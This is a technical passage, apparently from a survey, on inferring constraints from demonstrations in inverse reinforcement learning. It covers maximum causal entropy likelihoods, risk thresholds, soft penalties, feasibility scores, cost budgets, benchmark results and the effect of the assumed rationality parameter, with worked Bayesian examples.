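The trajectory formula can favour risky actions if it is extended to uncertain outcomes by weighting each possible trajectory by exp(βR) times the probability of the chance events in it. Suppose β is 1 and the demonstrator can take a sure reward of 2 or an even gamble on 4 or 0, which has the same expected reward. The sure reward has weight e² ≈ 7.4 and the gamble has weight ½e⁴ + ½e⁰ ≈ 27.8, so the model predicts that the demonstrator gambles with probability 0.79. Under this model, declining the gamble once is 4.8 times as likely if gambling is prohibited as if it is allowed.

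Under this weighting, a demonstrator who gambles also wins 98 percent of the time. The exponential has changed the odds of a fair coin, as if the demonstrator could choose the outcome as well as the action. Raising β, which should describe a better decision-maker, increases the predicted probability of gambling to 0.96 at β = 2. If losing gives a reward of −10 instead of 0, the model at β = 1 still predicts the gamble with probability 0.79, even though the gamble's expected reward is now −3. Hardly any sensible demonstrator would take that bet, yet each refusal would count as 4.7-to-1 evidence that gambling is prohibited.

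Maximum causal entropy avoids this by letting each choice depend only on outcomes that chance has already revealed. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, applied it to constraints, using a recursion that Ziebart had derived. With β written out, which they leave at 1, the recursion is

Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)],

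V_t(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_t(s, a)),

P(a | s, C) = exp(β[Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)]).

The sum covers the actions that C allows in s, and forbidden actions have probability zero. E averages over the next state s′, using the environment's transition probabilities. The calculation starts at the last time step and works backwards.

Averaging the rewards before taking the exponential makes the gamble worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as the sure reward. The demonstrator therefore gambles with probability 0.5, and declining favors a constraint against gambling by 2 to 1. In the version with a loss of 10, the probability of gambling falls to 0.7 percent, so declining is almost no evidence for the constraint.

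| Demonstrator model at β = 1 | Probability of "right" at the fork | Bayes factor from one "left" | Probability of the even gamble | Bayes factor from one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories weighted by exponentiated reward | 0.80 | 5 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| Boltzmann choice on optimal action values | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.80 | 5 | 0.50 | 2 |

Switching to maximum causal entropy corrects the treatment of random transitions, but the likelihood still depends on how the modeller represents the environment, because the number of available trajectories still affects it. The model also assumes that demonstrators care only about expected reward, so using it can lead to inferring a constraint when a demonstrator is only avoiding risk.

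### How much risk a rule allows

When actions have uncertain outcomes, a demonstrator can follow every rule and still enter a forbidden state by accident. McPherson and colleagues therefore apply the constraint to the choice of action. Each forbidden state x has a threshold ψ(x), and an action is allowed only if its probability of leading directly to x is no higher than ψ(x). A threshold of 0 permits no risk, and a threshold of 1 makes the constraint inactive. An accidental visit to a state no longer rules out that the state is forbidden, because the likelihood depends on the risk the demonstrator accepted and not on the outcome.

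The threshold limits each step and each forbidden cell separately. Ten steps with a 1 percent risk each carry a combined risk of about 9.6 percent, yet each step satisfies a threshold of 0.01. An action with a 10 percent chance of landing in each of three forbidden cells satisfies a threshold of 0.25, despite a total risk of 30 percent. If the real rule limits the risk of the whole journey, as a safety regulation might, this family of hypotheses doesn't contain it.

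McPherson and colleagues also propose to learn ψ(x) from the demonstrations. Their likelihood is always highest at the lowest threshold that every demonstration satisfies. Lowering a threshold can remove actions but never add any, so it can only reduce the soft value of the starting state. That value sets the normalising constant in their formula, and a smaller constant makes the remaining behaviour more probable. For the same reason, the deterministic likelihood is highest when everything unvisited is forbidden.

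The learned threshold is thus the largest risk that anyone took in the recordings, subject to a lower limit that ensures every state has an allowed action. This is like estimating a speed limit from the fastest car on the road. If every driver obeys the limit, the estimate can't be too high, and it rises towards the true limit as more drivers pass. But a single speeding driver is enough to push it too high.

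A prior over thresholds would give a more cautious answer. Suppose the candidate thresholds are 0.05 and 0.25, with equal prior probability, and a demonstrator turns down an action whose risk is 0.2. Suppose also that half of all demonstrators would take this action if the rule allowed it. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then 0.05, but its posterior probability is only 67 percent.

McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid world. The agents could move in eight directions and tried to minimise the distance travelled. One move in ten went in one of the other seven directions at random. Every constraint, true or candidate, had a threshold of 0.25. As in Scobee and Sastry's simulation, the agents chose actions according to the demonstrator model that the method assumes.

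According to the paper's main text, the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by the fifth round. The caption to the results gives a less favourable account. The first three constraints greatly increased the likelihood, but the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth was correct, but for the sixth the algorithm chose a cell on the edge of the area that the demonstrators had visited, when it should have chosen one of the true constraints outside that area. The deterministic method also has difficulty with places that few demonstrators would visit anyway.

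The experiment also provides little evidence about learning risk tolerance. An agent that heads straight for a cell enters it with probability 0.9, and an agent that heads for a neighbouring cell slips into it with probability 0.1/7 (about 0.014). Any threshold between those two probabilities forbids the same actions. Distinguishing a tolerance of 0.25 from one of 0.05 would require a test whose actions carry many different risks.

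### Obeying a rule can count against it

To compare candidate constraints quickly, McPherson and colleagues compute a ratio F for each one. At β = 1, F is exp(V) at the start with the candidate added, divided by exp(V) without it. They obtain it during the same backward pass as the values, from

F_t(s) = Σ P(a | s, C) exp(E[log F_{t+1}(s′)]),

where the sum includes only the actions that remain allowed once the candidate is added. When outcomes are certain, the logarithm and the exponential cancel. F at the start is then 1 − p, the probability of avoiding the candidate throughout, and 1/F is the familiar Bayes factor. The computing cost grows at the same rate as in Scobee and Sastry's method, so allowing for chance costs little extra.

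The ranking gives the same Bayes factor, 1/F, to every demonstration that starts from a given state and obeys the candidate constraint. When outcomes are uncertain, this is correct only on average, because the formula for a whole sequence of actions uses the expected reward. A demonstrator may end up somewhere better or worse than expected, and then the terms that cancel in the deterministic case leave a remainder.

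Suppose a demonstrator can walk home in four steps or take a free ferry that lands at the east or west pier with equal probability. From the east pier, the way home takes two steps through X or eight steps around it. From the west pier, it takes four. Each step costs 1, and β is 1. The recursion gives a 73 percent probability of taking the ferry if X is open and 12 percent if X is forbidden.

Suppose the demonstrator takes the ferry, lands at the west pier and walks home without going near X. The product of the action probabilities gives a Bayes factor of 0.16, so the odds of a ban fall about sixfold. They fall because few people would risk landing at the east pier if the short way home from there were closed. If the demonstrator lands at the east pier instead and takes the eight-step route, the factor is 66 in favour of a ban.

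The ranking uses 1/F ≈ 3.3 in both cases, which is the geometric mean of 0.16 and 66. The error mostly averages out over hundreds of ferry trips, but over a few trips it can reverse the conclusion, so a posterior should use the product of the action probabilities from the recursion. The result about thresholds also depends on this choice. The strictest threshold that the data allow always ranks first by F, but not always by the product, because a demonstrator's willingness to take the ferry can be evidence against a stricter rule.

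### When the record contains only successes

People who collect demonstrations often discard the failures. This does no harm to the likelihood if failure has nothing to do with the demonstrator's choices, but with chance involved, risky choices fail more often and so go missing more often. The probability of a retained trajectory is

P(ξ | kept, C) = P(ξ | C) / P(kept | C),

where P(kept | C) is the probability that a demonstrator who obeys C produces a trajectory that the collector keeps.

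Suppose half of all demonstrators would take a shortcut along a cliff if it were allowed, half of those would fall, and the collector discards every fall. Without a ban, 50 of 100 demonstrators take the safe path and 25 survive the shortcut, so two thirds of the retained records show the safe path. Each safe-path record should therefore multiply the odds of a ban by 1.5, but an observer who ignores the selection multiplies them by 2. After ten retained records, all showing the safe path, the correct factor is 58 and the uncorrected one is 1,024. If nine in ten of those who take the shortcut fall, the correct factor after ten such records is only 2.6, because survivors of the shortcut would be rare even without a ban.

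The collector may also discard runs because they entered a forbidden state, in which case the environment's transition probabilities no longer cancel. Suppose a demonstrator walks past X ten times in one record, with a 1.4 percent risk of slipping into X each time. If X is open and the collector keeps every run, the record has an 87 percent chance of containing no slip. If X is forbidden and the collector removes every run with a slip, that chance is 100 percent. Each record without a slip therefore raises the odds that X is forbidden by about 15 percent, apart from any evidence in the demonstrator's choices. An observer can use this evidence only by knowing how the collector selected the runs, so the discarded runs, or at least their number, are worth requesting.

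### Computing a posterior from action values

A 9-by-9 grid has 81 cells, so there are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets of cells that might be forbidden. No observer can compute action values under all of them. Bayesian methods use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves between hypotheses, sampling each in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the sum over all hypotheses in Bayes' rule cancels.

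In the three-route example, suppose all hypotheses have equal priors and the sampler is at the hypothesis that only X is forbidden. If it proposes lifting the ban on X, the probability of the middle route falls from 0.982 to 0.119, so the sampler accepts with probability 0.119/0.982, or about 12 percent. If it proposes adding a ban on Y instead, the route's probability rises to 1, so the sampler always accepts. After many proposals, X is forbidden in about 89 percent of the visited hypotheses and Y in about 50 percent, as in the exact calculation.

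Every proposal requires the action values under a new set of constraints. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies this repeated planning as a key obstacle in reward inference. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, describe the same problem in constraint inference, where most methods must optimise a new policy at each iteration.

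Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), a 2022 method by Papadimitriou and colleagues, accepts suboptimal demonstrations and random environments. They report that it inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer policies. A hierarchical version infers constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combines the results. Dividing the 9-by-9 grid into nine blocks of nine cells, for example, would leave only 512 possible constraint sets per block. But the value of leaving a block depends on what is forbidden outside it, so an error in one block can affect the inference in the next.

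Liu and colleagues describe BICRL's likelihood as a product of maximum-causal-entropy action probabilities. The unknowns are a set of forbidden states and a penalty variable λ, which the method samples together from an uninformative prior. Their formula, like Scobee and Sastry's, omits β.

The formula adds λ times the logarithm of an indicator, which is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one. The added term is therefore zero for allowed actions and minus infinity for forbidden ones, so every positive λ gives the same hard constraint, and λ can't be estimated from the demonstrations. Estimating λ is only worthwhile if each violation carries a finite penalty. Papadimitriou and Brown, two of BICRL's three authors, use such a penalty in their later method.

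Liu and colleagues also describe BICRL as using the posterior from one run as the prior for the next. This is correct if each run uses new demonstrations. If the demonstrations stayed the same, each run would count the same evidence again. A single walk along the middle route should multiply the odds of a ban on X by 8.26, but after two runs it would multiply them by 68. A Markov chain uses the original prior and the full set of demonstrations at every step.

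The survey lists two ways to summarise the result: reporting the most probable constraint set, or averaging over the posterior to give each cell a probability of being forbidden. In the three-route example, only the averages show that the evidence concerns X far more than Y.

BICRL works with discrete states. For continuous states, the survey describes VICRL, a variational method from 2023 in which a neural network gives each state-action pair its own distribution over how permissible it is. VICRL can use either the trajectory likelihood or a causal one. The separate distributions make the computation manageable but can lose dependencies between constraints. In the three-route example, avoiding Y is slightly stronger evidence of a ban on Y if X is closed too, and two separate distributions can't represent that.

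Baert and colleagues (2023) extended maximum causal entropy to continuous problems without computing a posterior. In Liu and colleagues' notation, a neural network estimates φ(s, a), the probability that an action is allowed, and the method adds λ log φ(s, a) to the action's value. An action with φ = 0.01 loses 4.6λ in value but remains possible. Training alternates between finding a policy that fits the current φ and changing φ to make the demonstrated actions more probable under that policy.

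Their likelihood raises the probability of the action at step t to the power γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor. This keeps the likelihood of very long trajectories from shrinking towards zero, but it also gives later actions less weight. With γ = 0.9, a choice at step 20 that would normally count 10 to 1 for a constraint counts only 1.3 to 1. A forbidden region far from the start could therefore have little influence on what the method learns, even if the demonstrations show clear signs of it. For finite recordings, setting γ to 1 in the likelihood restores the full weight of each choice.

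## Allowing for demonstrators who sometimes break a constraint

A driver on the way to a hospital may exceed the speed limit, and a walker in a hurry may cut across a lawn that is closed. Under a hard-constraint likelihood, a single recording of either reduces the true rule's probability to zero. To avoid this, a modeller can give the demonstrator a finite penalty for each violation, multiply the trajectory's probability by a learned feasibility score between 0 and 1, or limit the average amount of violation over many trajectories. For a single task in a deterministic environment, all three can give the same trajectories the same probabilities. But they represent violations differently, so their predictions of the demonstrator's behaviour in another task differ.

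### A price for each violation

Let W(ξ) be the total penalty that trajectory ξ incurs, which is zero if ξ breaks no constraint. The likelihood is

P(ξ | W) = exp(β[R(ξ) − W(ξ)]) / Z(W),

where Z(W) is the sum of the numerator over every trajectory possible in the task, including those that break the constraint. A violation here is a choice with a price. Demonstrators mostly pay it when obeying would cost them more, and occasionally when it wouldn't, because they choose imperfectly.

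In the three-route example, suppose crossing X carries a penalty of 5, β is 1 and Y is allowed. The short route's net reward falls from −2 to −7. Demonstrators then take the middle route 93.6 percent of the time and cross X 4.7 percent of the time. With no constraint on X, they take the middle route 11.9 percent of the time and cross X 87.9 percent of the time. Each walk along the middle route therefore multiplies the odds that X is constrained by 7.87, slightly less than the 8.26 of the hard model, and each walk through X divides them by about 19.

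Suppose nine demonstrators take the middle route and one takes the short route. The hard model assigns probability 1 to X being allowed. Starting from even odds, the penalty model gives odds of about 6 million to 1 that X is constrained. If five demonstrators take each route, the penalty model instead gives odds of about 79 to 1 that X is allowed.

For N demonstrations, of which k cross X, the Bayes factor in favour of a penalty w on X is

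exp(−βwk) / [1 − p(1 − exp(−βw))]^N,

where p is the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would cross X and the demonstrator pays w at most once per trajectory. As w grows, the denominator approaches (1 − p)^N. If nobody crossed X, the result is the hard model's 1/(1 − p)^N, and if anybody did, the numerator drives it to zero.

| Penalty on X | Ten middle-route walks | Nine middle, one short | Five of each |
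|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 million | 210,000 | 71 |
| 5 | 910 million | 6 million | 1/79 |
| 10 | 1.47 billion | 67,000 | 1/3.5 trillion |
| 20 | 1.47 billion | 3 | less than 10⁻³⁴ |
| Hard constraint | 1.47 billion | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how much the result can depend on the penalty that the modeller picks. A penalty of 2 makes the short and middle routes equally attractive, so it fits an even split well, and the data favour it over no constraint by 71 to 1. The earlier odds of 79 to 1 were against a penalty of 5 specifically. An observer who thinks that penalties of 2 and 5 are equally likely if X is constrained should average the two Bayes factors, which gives about 36 to 1 in favour of a constraint.

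Data without violations can't determine the size of a large penalty. It would take 63 walks along the middle route to favour a hard constraint over a penalty of 5 by 20 to 1, and about 9,100 to favour it over a penalty of 10 by the same odds. Among large penalties, the posterior therefore has nearly the same shape as the prior. Violations are much more informative. With one crossing in ten walks, the best-fitting penalty is about 4.2.

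The emergency speeding example comes from *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Venable and colleagues, 2021). They wanted machines to reproduce the trade-offs people make between shared rules and their own aims. Their method learns a constraint value for states, actions and features and adds it to the known reward as a penalty within the maximum-entropy model. They combined this with multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's attention moves between competing considerations until they choose an option. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) named the constraint-learning method MESC-IRL and applied it to deterministic and random environments.

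A learned penalty measures how much demonstrators respect a rule, and the rule itself can be stricter. If most drivers ignore a speed limit, the method should learn a small penalty for speeding, however clear the law is. That penalty is right for a machine meant to predict traffic but too small for one meant to obey the law.

### A feasibility score

For continuous states, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hard model's yes-or-no test of feasibility with a neural network. The network gives each state-action pair a score φ(s, a) between 0 and 1, and the likelihood multiplies the scores along the trajectory:

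P(ξ | φ) = exp(βR(ξ)) × [φ(s₁, a₁) × … × φ(s_T, a_T)]^κ / Z(φ).

In their version, κ is 1. The survey by Liu and colleagues writes the weight on the feasibility term as β, but this weight differs from the rationality parameter, so κ is a safer name.

Taking logarithms shows that a score of φ has the same effect as a penalty of −(κ/β) log φ. For example, when κ and β are both 1, a penalty of 5 corresponds to a score of 0.0067. The two likelihoods are identical when the score and penalty match in this way, so the table above applies to both.

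The score and the fixed penalty give different predictions when β changes. Suppose a modeller keeps the score of 0.0067 and κ = 1 but raises β to 3 to describe a more capable demonstrator. The score is then equivalent to a penalty of only 1.7, less than the two steps that crossing X saves, so the model predicts that the demonstrator will cross X 2.7 times as often as it takes the middle route. With a fixed penalty of 5, raising β to 3 would almost eliminate crossings. Setting κ equal to β makes the predictions agree.

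Anwar and colleagues assume that demonstrators obey every constraint. They use a score because a network can learn a smooth function more easily than a set of forbidden pairs, not to describe rule-breaking. Training alternates between the policy and the network, as in the later method of Baert and colleagues. Each network update raises the scores of pairs in the demonstrations and lowers those of pairs the policy visits.

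Another term pulls the scores towards 1 so that the network doesn't mark everything the demonstrators never visited as forbidden. The method learns from simulated runs, so it doesn't need a formula for the environment's transitions.

Although the method assumes that demonstrators obey constraints, one violation does not erase what it has learned about a constraint. The two adjustments at X cancel once the policy crosses X as often as the demonstrators do. At β = 1 and without the extra term, the best-fitting score for X is 0.015 with nine middle-route walks and one short one, and 0.14 with five of each.

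A score of 0.14 means that the odds of crossing X are 0.14 times what the reward alone would predict. It is not the fraction of demonstrators who cross X, which is one half. In this example the score stays below one half until 78 percent of demonstrators cross X, so a modeller who forbids every pair with a score below one half would forbid X even if three quarters of the demonstrators crossed it.

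The product of the scores also does not behave like a probability that the trajectory is allowed, unless each pair is allowed or forbidden independently of the others. Suppose an observer is 90 percent sure that a lawn is open. The chance that ten steps across it are all allowed is still 90 percent, because one rule covers the whole lawn. Multiplying ten scores of 0.9 gives 35 percent, so the model penalises a long walk across the lawn much more than a short one, even though a single rule may cover both.

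The policy and the demonstrators both visit many of the same safe states, and each training update pushes the scores of those states both up and down. According to the survey, this slows learning and can lead the network to label safe states as forbidden. The survey describes a 2024 method by Peng and Billard that first identifies the states it can reliably classify as infeasible, then trains the classifier only on those states and the demonstrations.

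### A limit on average cost

The third approach gives the demonstrator an allowance. Each state-action pair has a cost c(s, a), and the demonstrator chooses a policy that maximises

E[R(ξ)] + H/β subject to E[c(ξ)] ≤ B,

where c(ξ) is the total cost along the trajectory, perhaps with later costs discounted, B is the budget, and H is the entropy, which is larger for more varied behaviour. The budget applies to the average. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, give the example of a limit of 3 units of energy. As a hard constraint it applies to every trip, but as a constraint on the average it permits a trip that uses 5 if others use less.

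In this model, only a policy can break the constraint, so a costly trajectory is not a violation. The model therefore also allows for bad luck in a random environment. The risk thresholds of McPherson and colleagues allowed for it too, but they limited each action separately, whereas a budget limits the total.

In a deterministic environment, the solution is

P(ξ | c, B) = exp(β[R(ξ) − λc(ξ)]) / Z(c, B),

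where λ is the smallest non-negative number that keeps the expected cost within B. This is the penalty likelihood again, except that the penalty now depends on the task. Let crossing X cost 1 and let the budget be 0.1, so that at most one walk in ten may cross. At β = 1, λ comes out at about 4.2, the penalty that fitted one crossing in ten.

If the middle route is closed, anyone who avoids X has to take eight steps. A demonstrator with a fixed penalty of 4.2 then crosses X on 86 percent of walks, because the detour now reduces reward by more than the penalty does. A demonstrator with a budget of 0.1 still crosses on only 10 percent, and λ rises to 8.2. A modeller could not tell these two demonstrators apart with any amount of data from the original task, but probably could with a few walks where the middle route is closed. If the modeller can choose where to collect demonstrations, it is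 useful to vary how much reward a demonstrator loses by obeying the constraint.

Gaurav and colleagues learn the cost function c without computing a likelihood. They fix the budget, because doubling both the cost and the budget gives the same constraint. Their method alternates between two steps. It finds the best policy under the current cost function, then changes the function to raise the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the budget. In theory, if only one policy achieves the demonstrators' expected reward, the method ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as theirs. The practical version uses approximations that remove this guarantee, and neither version produces a posterior or a Bayes factor.

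They compared their method with Anwar and colleagues' older method on two 7-by-7 grids and two versions of a task in which a cart balances a pole. The mean squared error between the learned and true constraints was 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.08 for their method, against 0.11, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.27 for the older one. They concede that the older method may need more careful tuning for each constraint. These tests don't vary how often the demonstrators break a constraint. In a separate test on slippery grids, a little noise in the demonstrations improved the learned constraint and a lot made it worse.

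The method has no parameter for imperfect choice. If the demonstrations are suboptimal, Gaurav and colleagues expect it to learn different constraints, under which the demonstrations would be optimal. An observer using it could therefore mistake a demonstrator's carelessness for the effect of a constraint.

### Tests with violating demonstrations

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) is the main test of how these methods handle violations. It uses five simulated robots, each with a forbidden range of positions. The Half-Cheetah, for instance, is a two-legged robot that earns reward for the distance it covers. It moves backwards more easily than forwards, so the constraint forbids going back beyond a certain line. The researchers trained agents that knew the constraints, recorded their behaviour and, for the main data sets, kept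 only runs without violations.

They then trained four methods on these recordings. GACL adapts an imitation method and puts the constraint straight into the reward as a logarithmic penalty. BC2L trains a classifier to separate demonstrated behaviour from the policy's own. MECL is the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, and VICRL is the benchmark's own variational method. Even with violation-free demonstrations, the learned policies often broke the constraint:

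| Method | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 42% |
| BC2L | 47% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 84% |
| MECL | 40% | 0% | 73% | 19% | 88% |
| VICRL | 0% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 59% |

The researchers made the demonstrating agents take random actions until 20, 50 or 80 percent of the trajectories contained a violation. As this share rose, the learned policies broke the constraint more often and collected less reward before doing so. GACL and BC2L were affected most. MECL was the most robust, possibly because its score can settle at an intermediate value when demonstrators sometimes enter a forbidden region, but its performance still dropped sharply at 80 percent.

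These percentages count trajectories, and a Half-Cheetah trajectory has 1,000 steps. A single forbidden step puts the whole trajectory in the violating group, so even at 80 percent the agents could have spent very little time in the forbidden region. The violations are also accidents caused by random actions, whereas drivers speed to save time and do it most where the temptation is greatest. A penalty model predicts more violations where there is more to gain, so it might do better or worse with real rule-breakers than with these agents.

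*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) reran the Half-Cheetah test with a method that learns the constraint as a plain reward term. This method collected more reward than MECL at all three levels of violation, though the difference was statistically significant only at the 20 percent level. GACL collected no reward before its first violation. GACL's poor results in the original benchmark therefore do not show that every reward-based method fails when demonstrators break constraints.

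In the rerun, both MECL and the new method broke the constraint in almost no test episodes. This is hard to reconcile with the 40 percent that the benchmark reported for MECL after training on clean data. Chance and the choice of average may explain much of the gap, because the benchmark figure had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across five training runs, and Hugessen and colleagues reported an average that leaves out the most extreme results. Whatever the cause, small differences between methods on this task deserve little weight.

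All of these scores measure the learned policy, which can behave well even when the constraint behind it is wrong. The benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues shows this on four 7-by-7 grids where the true constraints are visible. Most of the methods learned policies that closely matched the demonstrator's, but the constraint sets they recovered differed significantly from the true ones and were usually too large. The extra forbidden cells would not affect a robot that only performs the demonstrated task, but they might block one with a new destination.

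### Is a penalty only another reward?

One objection to putting the constraint into the reward is that it is then no longer a rule. In the survey's example of two paths worth 10 and 9, Liu and colleagues showed that a learned ban still worked when the second path lost value, but a learned penalty did not. However large the learned penalty is, some new task will offer enough reward to outweigh it.

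The example assumes that demonstrators choose perfectly, so their behaviour shows only that the penalty is more than 1. The transfer fails because the learner settled on one value when the data also allowed any larger value. A posterior over penalties would at least show that the value was uncertain, although a prior favouring small penalties would lead to the same mistake.

A prohibition learned in one situation can also give wrong predictions in another. If drivers exceed the speed limit in emergencies, an observer who has learned a prohibition from ordinary journeys will wrongly predict that they keep to the limit on the way to a hospital. Modelling the constraint as a penalty does not help the observer tell a rule from a dislike, because someone who avoids mud at X except when the detour is long behaves like someone who sometimes ignores a sign there.

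Hugessen and colleagues defend the reward-based approach with a theorem and experiments. The usual methods learn a cost function c and, separately, a multiplier λ that enforces it, but only the product λc affects behaviour. If the family of possible cost functions includes every positive multiple of each member, learning c alone can achieve the same result, and this removes one of three nested optimisations.

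Their basic version broke constraints less often than MECL across the benchmark's five robots, by a statistically significant margin on three of four summary statistics. An improved version also collected more reward on all four. The largest gain came from a term that pulls the cost of demonstrated states towards zero. That term assumes that the demonstrators break no rules, so the good results with violating demonstrations are somewhat surprising. Results varied widely between training runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that their method is always better.

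They answer the objection about new tasks by arguing that the learned function is a constant multiple of a conventional cost function. An engineer can therefore remove it from the reward, impose it as a constraint in the new task, and compute a new λ for that task.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) later compared the two approaches formally in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They calculated how many samples the reward-based approach, which they call inverse reward correction, and the explicit-cost approach each need to reach a given accuracy. Their upper bound for learning an explicit cost is larger by a factor that grows as 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, that factor is 100, ignoring other constants. Because both figures are upper bounds, they don't prove that learning an explicit cost always needs more data,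 but they are consistent with the experience of Hugessen and colleagues.

The extra samples are used to estimate the reward each avoided action would have earned. This estimate separates actions that need a cost to explain their absence, like crossing X, from those that don't, like crossing Y. A reward correction doesn't need this estimate because it only has to make the demonstrator's policy optimal.

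The saving comes with a safety risk when the task changes. Yue and colleagues prove that a new reward or new transition probabilities can offset a reward correction, so that an agent optimising the corrected reward acts unsafely. Transferred cost functions preserve safety in the critical regions that the old and new tasks share, but the resulting policy is close to optimal only if the two tasks are sufficiently similar.

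This does not contradict the reply by Hugessen and colleagues, because the failure occurs when the learned term stays in the reward, and they propose removing it. The engineer then has to choose a budget for the new task, and the demonstrations don't determine what it should be. Suppose one demonstrator in ten crossed X and the penalty model gives a probability near one that X is constrained. A robot meant to behave like the demonstrators should get a budget of 0.1, while one meant to follow the rule they sometimes broke should get a budget of zero. Both robots can use the same penalty likelihood to interpret the demonstrations.

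## How rational to assume the demonstrator is

The rationality parameter β determines how much a detour counts as evidence. The more often demonstrators wander, the less a missed shortcut proves.

The table gives the Bayes factors from one walk along the middle route in the three-route example (2, 4 or 8 steps), each assuming that the other cell is open.

| β | Average steps wasted if nothing is forbidden | Factor for a ban on X | Factor for a ban on Y |
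|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.08 | 1.73 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 3.39 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 8.26 | 1.002 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 55.6 | 1.000006 |
| Limit of large β | 0 | infinite | 1 |

In the first row, the demonstrator chooses among the routes at random, and in the last it optimises perfectly. As β grows between these extremes, the evidence about X strengthens and the evidence about Y disappears.

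It may be easier to choose β from the column of wasted steps than to choose it directly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann model by assuming that a person settles for a good enough option, earning on average ε less than the best. Of all the choice distributions with that shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. A modeller who can't say whether β is 0.5 or 1 may still know whether people waste three quarters of a step or a quarter. The conversion depends on the options, though. At β = 0.1, the shortfall is 2.08 steps with everything open but 1.61 steps if X is closed, so fixing the shortfall across hypotheses is not the same as fixing β.

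### Both errors create false constraints

Suppose nothing is forbidden, the observer already knows that Y is open, and the demonstrator's β is 0.1. This demonstrator misses the short route on 58 percent of walks and has a 19 percent chance of missing it three times in a row. An observer who assumes β = 1 would treat three misses in a row as evidence of 563 to 1 for a ban on X. With the correct β, the evidence is only 5.2 to 1. Starting from even odds, the observer becomes 99.8 percent sure that X is banned, when the correct β would give 84 percent.

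If the true β is 1 but the observer assumes 0.1, the observer can become far too confident that Y is forbidden. Suppose X is forbidden, the observer knows this, and the demonstrator takes the middle route ten times. The observer's probability for a ban on Y rises from 0.5 to 0.994, when it should rise only to 0.545. This happens because, if Y is allowed, the model predicts the long route on 40 percent of walks at β = 0.1 but on fewer than 2 percent at β = 1, so the observer wrongly treats ten walks without it as strong evidence of a ban.

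Overestimating β leads to false constraints on shortcuts that demonstrators happened to miss, while underestimating it leads to false constraints in places they had no reason to go. Such places make up most of a typical map, so underestimating β could produce many more false constraints than overestimating it.

More data usually fixes the first error quickly. Under a hard-constraint model, one trip through X rules out a ban on X, and a demonstrator with β = 0.1 has only a 0.4 percent chance of missing X on ten walks in a row. The second error lasts longer. With X closed, a demonstrator with β = 1 goes through Y about once in 56 walks, and each walk before the first visit multiplies the odds of the mistaken ban on Y by 1.67. There is a 48 percent chance that 40 walks include no visit to Y, in which case those odds reach about 800 million to 1.

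Methods that return a single constraint set can make the same error. At a threshold of 0.1, Scobee and Sastry's greedy search can add a cell that at least 9.5 percent of demonstrators would otherwise have crossed. Far fewer than that would cross Y if β is 1, but if the modeller sets β to 0.1, the search can add Y after a single walk.

### What reward learning shows about the two errors

The most direct tests of the effect of a wrong β come from work that infers rewards. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people giving feedback on a 10-by-10 grid. Each tile had one of four colours, and each colour had its own unknown reward. The simulated people gave demonstrations, compared two trajectories, or made emergency stops of a moving robot.

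They compared three learners. One always assumed β = 1, another knew the true value, and the third estimated β from 20 earlier pieces of feedback, five for each of four rewards it already knew. Each learner then inferred a new reward from five pieces of feedback. The main score was regret, the reward an agent loses by following the inferred reward instead of the true one.

When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the learner that assumed β = 1 had far higher regret than the learner that estimated β. Estimating β worked about as well as knowing its true value. When people were more rational than the learner assumed, the mistake barely affected regret. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a modeller without a good estimate of β should choose a value that is more likely to be too low than too high.

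Their appendix adds a qualification that matters for constraints. When they measured error in the inferred tile rewards instead of regret, assuming too low a β did make the results worse. The learner's beliefs were less accurate, but the behaviour based on them was still good. Similarly, a false ban on Y would do no harm until a robot needed to go through Y.

Ghosal and colleagues also explain the asymmetry by proving that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The result applies directly to constraints. If nothing is forbidden, a walk along the middle route has probability below exp(−2β), so a careless detour counts more heavily against the truth when the observer assumes a higher β.

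Another of their propositions is that if the person chooses perfectly, the true reward maximises the likelihood whatever β the learner assumes, which would make a low β safe. But the printed proof omits the normalising sum, which differs between rewards. A false reward can have a higher likelihood than the true one if it makes the chosen option stand out more. The claim also fails for constraints. If a perfect demonstrator takes the middle route because X is closed, an observer who assumes β = 0.1 still gets evidence for a false ban on Y. Erring on the low side, as advised, protects against false bans on missed shortcuts but makes false bans on Y more likely.

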